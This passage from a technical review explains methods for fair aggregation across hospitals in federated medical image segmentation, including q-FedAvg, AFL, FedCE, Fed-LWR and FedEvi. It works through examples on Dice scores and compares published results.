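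A method's effect on the spread varies between papers as much as the baseline does. FedCE lowered the spread by 0.62 in Jiang and colleagues' experiments and by 2.89 in Yan and colleagues' (dividing by n in both). CFFL, which was designed for collaboration fairness, raised the spread by 0.27 in the first set of experiments and lowered it by 0.25 in the second.

A spread from one paper therefore shouldn't be used to judge a method in another, because the differences between set-ups are larger than most of the reported gains. Within one paper, a gain of a point or less needs to be confirmed by repeated runs. In Siomos and colleagues' prostate table, eight of the nine methods have published spreads between 1.65 and 1.96. If their training varied as little as Jiang and colleagues', a difference of 0.3 might just be detectable. If it varied as much as in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, the order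 of those eight methods isn't evidence that any of them is fairer than another. The same caution applies to Yan and colleagues' method, Fed-LWR, which has a spread of 0.97 compared with 1.65 for FedCE. Its improvement over FedAvg, from 4.54 to 0.97, is much harder to attribute to chance, although it too lacks repeated runs.

### Small structures and empty masks

More patients and more runs would not remove every misleading difference, because of how Dice treats small structures. The earlier example of outlines that differ by one pixel extends to any circular lesion. If its radius is r and the model's outline is too wide by a distance d all the way round, then

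Dice = 2r² ÷ (r² + (r + d)²) ≈ 1 − d ÷ r

For a sphere in a 3D scan, the squares become cubes and the loss is about one and a half times as large. An outline that is 1 mm too wide gives these scores:

| Radius of lesion | Dice, circle | Dice, sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 10 mm | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 20 mm | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 40 mm | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Suppose two hospitals both use 2D images. At the first, a fifth of lesions have a radius of 5 mm and the rest 20 mm. At the second, the proportions are reversed. If the model's outlines are off by 1 mm everywhere, the mean Dice scores are 92.5 at the first hospital and 84.6 at the second. A method could close this gap only by making the outlines more accurate at the second hospital than at the first, either by improving them at the second or by worsening them at the first.

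In the brain tumour results of Naseer and colleagues, scores fall as the regions get smaller, as expected. FedAvg scored 0.827 on the whole tumour, 0.587 on its core, and 0.506 on the part that takes up contrast agent, with each region contained in the one before. Size is probably not the only reason, since the inner regions may also be harder to recognise.

Images with nothing to outline cause a different problem. Any stray pixel brings Dice to zero, and if neither the expert nor the model marks anything, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, so researchers have to choose a value or leave the image out. Suppose a hospital has 100 test slices, 20 of them empty. The model averages 0.85 on the other 80 and correctly leaves 15 of the empty ones blank. The hospital's score depends on the rule:

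| Rule for empty slices | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave out all 20 | 85 |
| Count the 15 correct blanks as 1 and the five false alarms as 0 | 83 |
| Count all 20 as 0 | 68 |

A second hospital with the same model quality but no empty slices scores 85 under every rule, so the gap between the two hospitals can be 0, 2 or 17 points depending on the rule. Calculating Dice once per patient, over all slices together, avoids most of this variation for organs that every patient in the data has, such as the prostate. It does not help when a patient has no lesion.

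### What a sound report would contain

A paper that claims its method is fairer should report each site's number of test patients and its score in every training run. It should also say whether the data were split by patient, which formula was used for the spread and how empty masks were scored. For lesions, it should add the typical lesion size at each site and a second measure that does not automatically get worse as lesions get smaller, such as the average distance in millimetres between the predicted and reference outlines.

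Sites with a dozen patients need cross-validation, in which researchers divide the patients into groups, test on each group in turn and train on the rest. Manthe and colleagues used it in their brain tumour benchmark. At HK, cross-validation would raise the number of test patients from two or three to 12. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the site's score would fall from 4.2 points with two patients to about 1.7 with 12.

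The paper should then give a confidence interval for the difference in spread between the two methods. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap:

1. At each site, draw patients at random from the test results, with replacement, until there are as many as before.
2. Calculate both methods' site scores on the drawn patients, then both spreads and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

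Researchers can also draw a training run at random for each bootstrap sample, from at least five runs per method, to include some of the variation from training. The same samples can give an interval for the change at the weakest site, provided they chose that site beforehand, for example from validation scores. The bootstrap cannot give a reliable interval for a site with two test patients, because only three draws are possible: the first patient twice, the second twice, or one of each.

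## Methods that give more weight to sites with high error

FedAvg sets each hospital's weight before training starts, usually by its number of images, and does not change it if the shared model does badly there. Several methods instead raise a hospital's weight when its loss is high, and the most extreme of them uses only the loss of the worst hospital.

### Minimax training

FedAvg's objective assumes that future users will come from the sites in the same proportions as the training data. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object that this is often false. A company might train mostly on expensive phones, for example, when most of its customers have cheap ones. Since nobody knows the right mix in advance, they minimise the loss on the worst possible mix:

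minimise over w: max over λ of Σₖ λₖ × Fₖ(w)

Here λₖ is site k's share of the mix, and the shares add up to 1. (In EAGLE, λ meant something else.) The worst mix always consists of only the site with the highest loss. If hospital A has a loss of 0.10 and hospital B a loss of 0.30, an even mix has a loss of 0.20, and shifting the mix entirely to B raises the loss to 0.30. The method therefore minimises the highest loss at any site, which is why people call it minimax training. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) shows that the worst case still falls on a single site when each site's future data may also differ somewhat from its training data.

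The training algorithm, AFL, works like a game between two players, one lowering the loss and the other choosing the mix:

1. Change the model a little in the direction that lowers Σ λₖFₖ.
2. Add γ × Fₖ to each share λₖ, where γ is a step size, then adjust the shares so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
3. Repeat, and use the average of the models from all the steps as the final model.

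With γ = 0.5, the shares of A and B move from 50/50 to 45/55 after one step, and to 40/60 after two if the losses stay the same. B's share keeps growing as long as its loss is higher, so B can end up with all the weight.

Mohri and colleagues designed the algorithm for a small number of participants, as *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* points out, so it suits hospitals in that respect. But it updates the shares after every training step, so participants must communicate constantly with the server. *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (2021) reduces this communication by letting participants train for several steps between exchanges with the server.

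Like the worst-site score, minimax training counts only the worst site. In Mohri and colleagues' test on census records, people with and without a doctorate stood in for two sites. AFL raised accuracy for people with a doctorate from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. Most people in the data had no doctorate, so overall accuracy also fell by two points.

Giving more weight to sites with high error can also make the model depend on very little data. Mohri and colleagues derive a limit on how much higher the loss can be on new data than on the training data. One part of this limit grows with √(Σ λₖ² ÷ nₖ), where λₖ is site k's share of the weight and nₖ is its number of training examples. Under FedAvg's usual weights, this is √(1 ÷ n), where n is the total number of examples over all sites. If all the weight goes to site k, it is √(1 ÷ nₖ). For HK, which has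 157 of the 1,856 slices in Zhu and colleagues' prostate data, that is 3.4 times as large as under FedAvg. Mohri and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing weights that are far from the sites' shares of the data.

### The q-FFL objective

Li and colleagues wanted something between the average and the worst case. Their objective, q-FFL (q-fair federated learning), raises each site's loss to a power:

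f_q(w) = Σₖ pₖ ÷ (q + 1) × Fₖ(w)^(q + 1)

where pₖ is the site's usual weight, such as its share of the images. At q = 0 this is Σ pₖFₖ, the ordinary objective. For any q, the gradient is

Σₖ pₖ × Fₖ^q × ∇Fₖ

so training multiplies each site's usual weight by its loss to the power q. If A and B are the same size and have losses of 0.10 and 0.30, their weights are:

| q | Weight of A | Weight of B | Power mean of the losses |
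|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.200 |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 0.224 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 0.241 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 0.267 |
| 20 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 0.290 |

The last column is (Σ pₖFₖ^(q + 1))^(1 ÷ (q + 1)). The model that minimises this quantity also minimises f_q, because taking a root does not change which model has the lowest value. The quantity equals the ordinary average, 0.20, at q = 0 and approaches the highest loss, 0.30, as q grows. With a large enough q, q-FFL is therefore practically the same as minimax training.

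The weights depend only on the ratio between the losses. Losses of 0.01 and 0.03 would also give 25/75 at q = 1, even though both hospitals would have excellent outlines. Unlike AFL's shares, the weights use only the current losses, so they return to 50/50 as soon as B's loss matches A's.

### q-FedAvg step by step

A site can't minimise Fₖ^(q + 1) by ordinary training on small batches, because it is a power of an average and not an average over images. Li and colleagues' algorithm, q-FedAvg, gets around this by training on the ordinary loss and rescaling the result:

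1. The server sends the current model w to the sites.
2. Each site calculates the loss Fₖ of this model on its training images.
3. It trains the model as in FedAvg, which gives wₖ, and calculates the change dₖ = w − wₖ.
4. It multiplies the change by Fₖ^q and sends the result to the server, together with one number that the server needs for the size of the step.
5. The server updates the model:

w ← w − Σₖ Fₖ^q dₖ ÷ Σₖ (Fₖ^q + qL × Fₖ^(q − 1) × ‖dₖ‖²)

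Here ‖dₖ‖² is the sum of the squared parameter changes, and L is 1 divided by the best step size at q = 0. Without the last term, the server would average the changes using the weights in the table. The last term shortens the step, because raising the loss to a power can increase the objective's curvature. Researchers can then tune the step size once, at q = 0, and reuse it for every other q.

At q = 0, the q-FedAvg formula gives an equal-weight average of the sites' models. Li and colleagues account for size by choosing devices at random, with devices that hold more data more likely to take part. Hospitals normally all take part in every round, so their size has no effect on the average unless someone adds it to the formula. A comparison of q-FedAvg with size-weighted FedAvg may therefore change both how much weight high-error sites get and whether sites are weighted by size.

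### What the server must know, and how to choose q

AFL needs every site's loss. In q-FedAvg, the server can calculate each site's loss from what the site sends, or at least narrow it down to two values, even though the sites do not send their losses directly. The server also has to trust the sites, because a hospital that overstated its loss would gain influence over the model.

There is no standard value of q. Li and colleagues chose 0.001 for the Shakespeare text and 5 for the vehicle sensors. On the vehicle sensors, q = 5 raised the average accuracy of the worst tenth of devices from 43.0% to 69.9%, while the best tenth lost 1.7 percentage points and overall accuracy rose slightly. Li and colleagues recommend training several models with different values of q and comparing them on validation data. This comparison is harder with few patients. Zhu and colleagues set aside a tenth of each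 hospital's patients for validation, which is about one person at the smallest hospitals.

Li and colleagues also compared q-FFL with AFL on photographs of three types of clothing, treating each type as a site. Accuracy on shirts, the worst type, was 66.0% with ordinary training, 71.4% with AFL and 74.7% with q-FFL at the larger of two values of q. But the larger q also lowered accuracy on pullovers from 84.5% to 77.9% and on T-shirts from 85.9% to 78.7%. It is surprising that q-FFL beat AFL on shirts, because AFL optimises performance on the worst type. They suspect that AFL's objective is harder to train on because it is not smooth.

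### When high loss comes from hard cases or bad labels

A site's loss may be high because FedAvg has given it too little influence on the model, and then extra weight can help. But the loss may also be high because the site has difficult cases or bad labels. It then stays high no matter how much weight the site gets, and the extra weight makes the model worse for the other sites.

RUNMC in Zhu and colleagues' prostate data is probably such a case, since it scored no better with local training than with FedAvg. With 1 − Dice as the loss, equal starting weights and q = 2, RUNMC would get about a third of the total weight, more than any other hospital. HK would get just over a quarter, which is easier to justify because HK has benefited greatly from the other hospitals' data and might benefit further.

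Mohri and colleagues use an example in a proof to show an advantage of minimax training, but it also shows how badly the method can handle noisy labels. In segmentation terms, suppose that experts at hospital A always mark a certain kind of pixel as tumour, while experts at hospital B mark it as tumour half the time, at random. The model must give all such pixels the same probability of being tumour, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's label.

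| Training objective | Probability of tumour | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Highest loss | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

B's labels are as random as coin tosses, so no model can get its loss there below 0.69. Minimax training brings both losses to 0.69, but only by making the model completely unsure about pixels that A's experts always label the same way. Mohri and colleagues warn that their method does not reduce bias in the training data.

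Systematic differences in labels are less destructive but still misleading. If B's experts draw wider outlines than experts at the other hospitals, giving B more weight will make the model's outlines wider. B's score will rise and the other hospitals' scores will fall, although the model is no better at finding the organ.

Bujotzek and colleagues found that poor labels harmed FedAvg more when they were concentrated at some sites. Weighting by loss would probably add to the harm, because poor labels also raise a site's loss. EAGLE partly avoids this by subtracting each site's best achievable loss, but it needs a good estimate of that loss. Jiang and colleagues left fairness for sites with noisy data to future work.

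### q-FedAvg on prostate and retinal images

Jiang and colleagues (2023) and Yan and colleagues (2024) both compared q-FedAvg with FedAvg on segmentation. Each cell gives the FedAvg result first and the q-FedAvg result second:

| Source | Task | Mean Dice | Worst-site score | Published spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Retina, 6 sites | 78.27 → 80.85 | 40.81 → 44.68 | 18.66 → 17.80 |
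| Jiang and colleagues | Prostate, 6 sites | 87.82 → 87.99 | 83.87 → 84.27 | 2.90 → 2.52 |
| Yan and colleagues | Prostate, 6 sites | 88.78 → 88.88 | 80.66 → 83.32 | 4.54 → 3.67 |
| Yan and colleagues | Retina, 4 sites | 84.63 → 85.41 | 72.68 → 77.83 | 7.79 → 6.32 |

All three measures improved in all four tests. The spread fell by 5% and 13% in Jiang and colleagues' tests and by 19% in both of Yan and colleagues' tests. These percentages are comparable even though the two papers use different formulas for the standard deviation. Neither paper's main text gives the value of q. Both teams were comparing q-FedAvg with a new method of their own, so they had little reason to tune it carefully.

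The scores for individual sites are less encouraging than the averages. In Yan and colleagues' prostate test, the weakest site gained 2.66 points, but site 3 lost 3.36 and site 5 lost 2.04. These two losses alone would have reduced the spread from 4.55 to 3.82, and the gains alone only to 4.22. Much of the improvement in fairness therefore came from lower scores at sites 3 and 5.

On retinal images, site 2 gained 7.80 points and site 1 lost 4.87. Site 1 had been the second-weakest site, and it ended more than four points below its score with local training. With 1 − Dice as the loss and q = 1, site 1's weight would have risen from 25% to 28%, but site 2's would have risen to 44%. A weak site can thus gain weight and still do worse if an even weaker site with different images gains more weight. Yan and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

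Jiang and colleagues' retinal results most clearly show the limits of weighting by loss. Site 5 gained 3.87 points but remained 35 points below its score with local training. If its training loss was as high as its test results suggest, it would have had almost half of the total weight at q = 1, so either q was small or extra weight could not solve the problem.

The mean on this task rose mainly because of gains at sites that were already doing well, with site 1 up 4.90 points and site 3 up 4.09. CFFL, a collaboration-fairness method, raised site 1 by 4.38 points but left site 5 almost unchanged. The gains at sites 1 and 3 may therefore come from moving away from FedAvg's size-based weights and have little to do with the sites' losses.

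In prostate segmentation, q-FedAvg raised the scores of the two weakest sites by 1.01 and 0.40 points, and no site lost more than 0.60, so there was little levelling down. The spread across sites, calculated with n as the divisor, fell by about 0.35. This fall would be more than twice its standard error if q-FedAvg varied between runs as little as FedCE did.

### q-FedAvg under simulated appearance shift

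Naseer and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from q-FedAvg. They chose q = 1 after trying 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 in a pilot. Over five matched seeds on brain tumours with simulated appearance shift, the worst-site score averaged 0.508 for q-FedAvg and 0.502 for FedAvg (p = 0.436). The gap between the best and worst sites was slightly wider with q-FedAvg, at 0.094 compared with 0.087, because the best site improved by about twice as much as the worst. In the single run on the full data, the gap was slightly narrower with q-FedAvg, at 0.081 compared with 0.085.

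The effect may have been small partly because the sites' losses were too similar. If the loss were 1 − Dice, it would be about 0.50 at the worst site and 0.41 at the best. At q = 1, the weights of these two sites would be about 28% and 23%, close to the 25% that each of four equal sites gets under FedAvg. Naseer and colleagues call q-FedAvg "a promising default" for appearance shift, but their results are also consistent with no benefit.

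### FedUFO and variance penalties

Zhang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Unified fair federated learning for digital healthcare*, report results on a "prostate" dataset of 287,237 cancer records in tables, with entries such as age and year of diagnosis. The task is to sort the records into ten categories, and the sites are artificial divisions of the records. These results are easy to mistake for segmentation results, but they provide no direct evidence about outlining a prostate, and their accuracy figures are not comparable with Dice scores.

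The objective behind FedUFO is the average loss plus a penalty for the variance of the losses. This is hard to minimise in federated training, so FedUFO uses a limited form of minimax training instead. After each round, the server multiplies each site's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that site's loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and then keeps them within a distance ρ of equal weights. With ρ = 0 the weights stay equal, and without this limit the method becomes minimax training, so ρ plays much the same role as q.

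Zhang and colleagues compared FedUFO with AFL and q-FedAvg on four sets of medical records. These are the accuracies at the worst site, in percent:

| Records | FedAvg | AFL | q-FedAvg | FedUFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal heart monitoring | 95.32 | 94.15 | 92.98 | 96.49 |
| "Prostate" cancer records | 79.11 | 77.41 | 79.22 | 79.98 |
| COVID-19 | 62.85 | 62.15 | 62.15 | 64.12 |
| Seriously ill hospital patients | 54.29 | 62.86 | 64.00 | 64.80 |

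AFL is designed to raise worst-site accuracy, but it lowered it on three of the four datasets. All three methods helped considerably on the records of seriously ill patients, which Zhang and colleagues had divided most unevenly among the sites, but that dataset has only 1,000 patients, so its test sets are small. On the fetal data, the sites were almost identical random samples, so weighting had little to correct.

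Kharaghani and colleagues used digits and photographs to test a direct penalty on the variance of the losses. Like EAGLE, this penalty can give a negative weight to a site with a very low loss. q-FFL never gives negative weights, so the levelling down in Yan and colleagues' prostate results must have another cause, such as conflicts between what different sites need from one shared model.

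## Methods that give more weight to sites whose data differ

A high loss does not show whether a hospital needs more influence on the shared model or just has difficult scans. FedCE, Fed-LWR and several later methods therefore measure how much a site's data, or the model trained on that data, differs from the rest. They raise the aggregation weight of sites that differ, assuming that ordinary averaging has neglected them.

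### The Shapley value and cheaper estimates

Jiang and colleagues designed FedCE (federated training via contribution estimation) for both performance fairness and collaboration fairness. They start from the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. A site's Shapley value is how much it improves the result, on average, when it joins a group of other sites.

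Suppose hospital A's data alone give a model that scores 70, hospital B's alone give 60, both together give 80, and no data give 0. A adds 70 if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, so its value is 45. B adds 60 or 10, so its value is 35. The two values add up to the joint score of 80. With more hospitals, if U(S) is the score of a model trained on group S, then

value of site i = average of U(S with i) − U(S)

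over all groups S that do not contain i, with every group size counting equally. Six hospitals can form 63 different groups, each of which needs its own training. Twenty hospitals can form more than a million.

Some methods need less computation because they use information that ordinary training already produces. CFFL measures a site's contribution by accuracy on validation data. CGSV uses the cosine similarity between the site's update and the combined update, which is 1 when both change the model's parameters in the same direction and 0 when the directions are at right angles, so it gives more credit to sites that agree with the majority. IDA, which Siomos and colleagues describe, also gives more weight to models close to the shared one, whereas FedCE gives more weight to sites that differ from the others.

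### How FedCE sets the weights

FedCE compares each site with all the others at once instead of with every possible group. A round works as follows:

1. Each site i trains the shared model as in FedAvg. Its update dᵢ is the resulting change in the parameters.
2. The site removes its own part from the average update d, which leaves the average update of the other sites: d₋ᵢ = (d − pᵢdᵢ) ÷ (1 − pᵢ). Here pᵢ is the site's current aggregation weight. The same subtraction on the models' parameters gives a model built without site i.
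3. The direction term is 1 minus the cosine similarity between dᵢ and d₋ᵢ. It is high when the site pulls the model in a different direction from the others.
4. The error term is 1 minus the Dice score, on site i's validation images, of the model built without site i.
5. FedCE rescales each term so that it adds up to 1 over the sites, then either multiplies the two terms or adds them. These are the two versions of the method.
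6. It adds the result to the site's total from earlier rounds. The totals, rescaled to add up to 1, are the new aggregation weights.

None of this needs extra training. But in the published algorithm, a site subtracts its new update from the previous round's average because the new average does not exist yet, so the result only approximates the update of the other sites.

### One round with three hospitals

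Suppose hospitals A and B have similar scans and hospital C's look different. The model has two parameters, and all three hospitals start with equal weight. A and B each send the update (1, 0), and C sends (0, 1). The average update from B and C is (0.5, 0.5), which is at 45 degrees to A's update, so A's direction term is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The average update from A and B is (1, 0), which is at right angles to C's update, so C's direction term is 1. Suppose also that the model built without A scores 0.90 at A, the model built without B scores 0.80 at B, and the model built without C scores 0.50 at C.

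| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction term | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Direction term, rescaled | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.631 |
| Error term | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Error term, rescaled | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| Weight, product version | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Weight, sum version | 15% | 22% | 63% |

Equal weights would have changed the model by (0.67, 0.33). The product version changes it by (0.15, 0.85), almost entirely in C's direction.

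The direction term partly corrects itself. If all three hospitals sent the same updates again, A and B would now be the ones that differed from the weighted average, and the rescaled direction terms would be 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35. The accumulated totals respond more slowly. If all three hospitals had equal terms in the second round, the product version would add 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11 to each total, and C's weight would fall from 85% to 63%, even though C no longer differed from the others.

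### Results on retinal and prostate images

Jiang and colleagues compared FedCE with FedAvg and the two collaboration-fairness methods over three training runs. The spreads divide by n − 1.

| Method | Retina: mean | Worst site | Spread | Prostate: mean | Worst site | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.27 | 40.81 | 18.66 | 87.82 | 83.87 | 2.90 |
| CFFL | 79.81 | 41.12 | 19.02 | 87.50 | 82.11 | 3.20 |
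| CGSV | 77.96 | 33.79 | 21.80 | 87.67 | 83.47 | 2.91 |
| FedCE, product | 83.08 | 57.30 | 12.70 | 88.31 | 85.68 | 2.22 |
| FedCE, sum | 82.92 | 54.42 | 14.03 | 88.22 | 84.99 | 2.43 |

The product version caused very little levelling down. On each task, it scored below FedAvg only at the site with the most images, by 0.54 points on retinal images and 0.65 on prostate images.

The worst retinal site is the one with the unusual image format. CGSV lowered its score by seven points and FedCE raised it by 16, as one would expect from methods that treat disagreement in opposite ways. At the other five retinal sites, the mean score was 85.8 with FedAvg, 87.6 with CFFL and 88.2 with FedCE, so most of FedCE's gain over FedAvg there did not require its particular weights.

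In an ablation study, Jiang and colleagues tested the direction term and the error term separately to see what each contributed. On retinal images, either term alone did worse than the two combined. On prostate images, each term alone did about as well as their product, and only their sum did better. But in the main results, the product did slightly better than the sum on prostate images, so there is no clear reason to prefer one version there.

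### What FedCE's "contribution" measures

Jiang and colleagues checked the contribution estimates by leaving each site out of training in turn and recording how much performance dropped. They treated each site's share of the total drop as its true contribution.

| Site | Share of training images | Share of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, site 5 | 9% | 44% |
| Retina, site 6 | 44% | 5.5% |
| Prostate, site 5 | 17% | 68% |
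| Prostate, site 6 | 35% | 5% |

FedCE's weights correlated strongly with these shares (0.93 to 0.96), while FedAvg's did not (−0.40 on retinal images and 0.03 on prostate images). Because there are only six sites and site 5's share is far larger than the others', the correlation mostly reflects whether a method gives site 5 the highest weight.

A site can get a high contribution score without helping the other sites. Leaving out prostate site 5 lowered the average Dice from 88.32 to 76.67. If that average covers all six sites and the other five hardly changed, site 5's own score must have fallen by about 70 points. FedCE's error term likewise measures how badly a model trained without a site's data performs at that site. This term is a reasonable measure of what the site needs from the training, but a poor basis for rewarding it for helping other sites.

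The free-rider test has a similar complication, because Jiang and colleagues used a separate score to detect the site with one copied image. This score multiplies the similarity between the site's update and the global update by the difference in error between the local and global models. When retinal site 6 was the free rider, its score at round ten was more than five times that of site 5, which had the next highest score.

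Another test, on prostate images, used similarity alone. The free rider's update became less and less similar to the global one and could be identified within 50 rounds. But low similarity raises a site's direction term, so the test shows that a server could detect and exclude a free rider, not that FedCE's weights would limit its influence.

### Fed-LWR and one weight per layer

A network's early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and its later layers to whole structures. A hospital with an unusual scanner may need more influence on some layers than on others. In Fed-LWR (layer-wise re-weighting), Yan and colleagues give each site a separate aggregation weight for every layer:

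1. After local training, the server averages the sites' models with equal weights and sends the result, the anchor, back to the sites.
2. Each site runs its own images through both its local model and the anchor, and records the features that every layer produces.
3. For each layer, it measures how similar the two sets of features are and sends the similarities to the server.
4. The server averages the local models again, one layer at a time, with more weight for sites whose features differ more from the anchor's.

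The similarity measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For one layer of the local model, take the table K that gives, for every pair of images, the dot product of their features. L is the same table for the anchor. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero,

CKA = (K · L) ÷ (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

where K · L multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖K‖ is √(K · K). CKA is 1 when both models treat the same pairs of images as alike, even if they store the information in different units. If two units swapped places, for instance, a direct comparison of the features would find a difference, but K would not change.

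The weight of site k at layer m is then

(1 − CKAₖₘ) ÷ Σᵢ (1 − CKAᵢₘ)

Suppose that three hospitals have CKA values of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96 at an early layer and 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95 at a later one. The third hospital gets half the weight at the early layer, and the second gets half at the later one. Fed-LWR adjusts the weights however small the differences are, so values of 0.998, 0.998 and 0.996 would also give the third hospital half the weight, even though all three local models would be nearly identical to the anchor.

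Yan and colleagues report that Fed-LWR achieved a mean of 93.25 on prostate images, up from 88.78 with FedAvg, and a spread of 0.97, down from 4.54. The weakest hospital gained 11.55 points, and only one hospital's score fell, by 0.36. On retinal images, the mean rose from 84.63 to 87.17 and the spread fell from 7.79 to 5.08. The weakest site gained 6.75 points and the strongest lost 0.97. Fed-LWR also beat local training at five of the six prostate sites and three of the four retinal sites.

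They tested two simpler versions on the prostate data:

| Version | Mean | Worst site | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 88.78 | 80.66 | 4.54 |
| Cosine similarity instead of CKA | 90.36 | 85.76 | 3.62 |
| CKA at one layer, one weight per site | 91.70 | 89.27 | 2.12 |
| Fed-LWR | 93.25 | 91.92 | 0.97 |

The last two rows differ in two ways. The simpler version uses one weight per site, and it measures similarity only at the last layer of the network's encoder. Averaging CKA over all layers into one weight per site would have shown whether separate weights matter or whether one layer provides too little information.

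A weak baseline may also have made the prostate gain larger. Siomos and colleagues got a mean of 92.77 from plain FedAvg on the six prostate sites with more rounds, a smaller step size and stacked slices, which differs from Fed-LWR's result by half a point. Reweighting may have partly compensated for training settings that did not suit FedAvg.

### FedEvi and two kinds of uncertainty

Neither FedCE nor Fed-LWR checks whether an unusual site is reliable. *FedEvi* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) tries to do so by separating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherently ambiguous images.

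Chen and colleagues' network outputs an amount of evidence for each class at every pixel. With no evidence for either "organ" or "background", it gives each a probability of 50%. With 50 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are the same, but they now reflect ambiguity in such pixels rather than a lack of evidence. By the paper's formulas, epistemic uncertainty falls from 0.19 in the first case to 0.005 in the second, while aleatoric uncertainty rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

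As their supplementary material for *FedEvi* sets out, the server first averages the local models using the old weights and sends this provisional model to the sites. Each site then calculates two numbers on its validation images. G is the provisional model's average epistemic uncertainty, which is high when the model has learned little about such images. R is the average of 1 ÷ (aleatoric uncertainty) for the site's own model, which is meant to be high when that model is reliable. The server updates the weights with

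new weight = old weight + G × R

and rescales them to add up to 1. The first weights are the sites' shares of the images.

| | Prostate: mean | Spread | Polyps: mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.77 | 3.83 | 76.84 | 12.46 |
| New training loss only | 86.69 | 2.84 | 78.60 | 9.99 |
| New loss and G | 87.65 | 2.40 | 85.15 | 4.32 |
| New loss and R | 87.06 | 2.78 | 85.20 | 4.95 |
| FedEvi (new loss, G and R) | 88.10 | 1.80 | 86.65 | 4.51 |

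The evidence-based network needs a different training loss, and on the prostate data that loss alone accounts for about half of the reduction in spread. On polyps, most of the improvement came from the weights given to sites. On retinal images from six sources, FedEvi cut the spread from 7.19 to 2.09. The weakest source's score rose from 73.57 to 87.44, while three others' scores fell by 0.28 to 1.20 points.

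Siomos and colleagues later ran FedEvi on their own versions of two of these tasks. On retinal images, the spread fell from 7.79 with FedAvg to 4.42 with FedEvi, and the mean rose by 3.2 points. On the prostate, where FedAvg already performed very evenly across sites, the spread fell from 1.80 to 1.69. FedEvi was again better and fairer than FedAvg, though on both tasks the spread fell by less than in the original paper.

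### FedCE in three papers

Yan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both compared their own methods with FedCE, so three groups have reported results for it. The table uses the product version for the results from the original FedCE paper and from Yan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues do not say which version they ran.

| Source | Task | Mean, FedAvg → FedCE | Published spread | Change in spread |
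|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Prostate, 6 sites | 87.82 → 88.31 | 2.90 → 2.22 | −23% |
| Yan and colleagues | Prostate, 6 sites | 88.78 → 91.57 | 4.54 → 1.65 | −64% |
| Chen and colleagues | Prostate, 6 sites | 85.77 → 86.48 | 3.83 → 3.89 | +2% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Retina, 6 sites | 78.27 → 83.08 | 18.66 → 12.70 | −32% |
| Yan and colleagues | Retina, 4 sites | 84.63 → 86.01 | 7.79 → 5.26 | −32% |
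| Chen and colleagues | Retina, 6 sites | 87.91 → 88.26 | 7.19 → 6.68 | −7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Polyps, 4 sites | 76.84 → 81.96 | 12.46 → 6.91 | −45% |

FedCE raised the mean in all seven comparisons and reduced the spread in six. These results are reassuring because they come from competitors, who had no reason to favor FedCE. Yan and colleagues found a larger effect on the prostate, perhaps partly because their FedAvg model performed less evenly across sites.

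Chen and colleagues' prostate result is the exception, and it depends on how the spread is calculated. Their published spreads are larger than those calculated from the site averages with either formula, probably because they calculated the spread in each of three runs and then averaged the results. The spread of the site averages (dividing by n) falls slightly, from 3.41 to 3.26. FedCE raised the weakest hospital, BIDMC, by 3.06 points but lowered UCL by 2.46, which made UCL the weakest.

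Fed-LWR's advantage over FedCE is also uneven. In Yan and colleagues' own retinal results, the two spreads are 5.08 and 5.26, too close to tell apart without repeated runs. Zhu and colleagues do not include FedCE, Fed-LWR or FedEvi among the shared-model methods in their fairness tables, so those tables cannot be used to rank the three. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* does compare six teams' weighting methods on the same brain tumour data, with 570 hidden test cases.

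### FedGS and small lesions

FedGS, by Schutte and colleagues, gives more weight to particular training images rather than to whole sites. When a batch contains a small lesion, the site increases that batch's contribution to the update it sends to the server, but trains locally as usual.

The enlargement depends on the ratio r of the image's area to the lesion's. For polyps, a lesion counts as small if r is at least 150. A small lesion's difficulty is tanh((log₁₀₀ r)²), which lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the lesion shrinks. The batch's scaling factor is 1 plus twice the average difficulty of its images, where images without a small lesion count as zero. For example, if one image in a batch of four has a polyp that covers 1/200 of its area and the other three have no small polyps, that polyp's difficulty is 0.87 and the batch's scaling factor is 1.43.

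Schutte and colleagues tested two networks on polyps and on liver tumours in CT scans:

| Task | Network | Small lesions, FedAvg → FedGS | Large lesions | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | SD-UTNet | 0.43 → 0.44 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Polyps | UTNet | 0.39 → 0.41 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.71 |
| Liver tumours | SD-UTNet | 0.427 → 0.481 | 0.634 → 0.619 | 0.604 → 0.599 |
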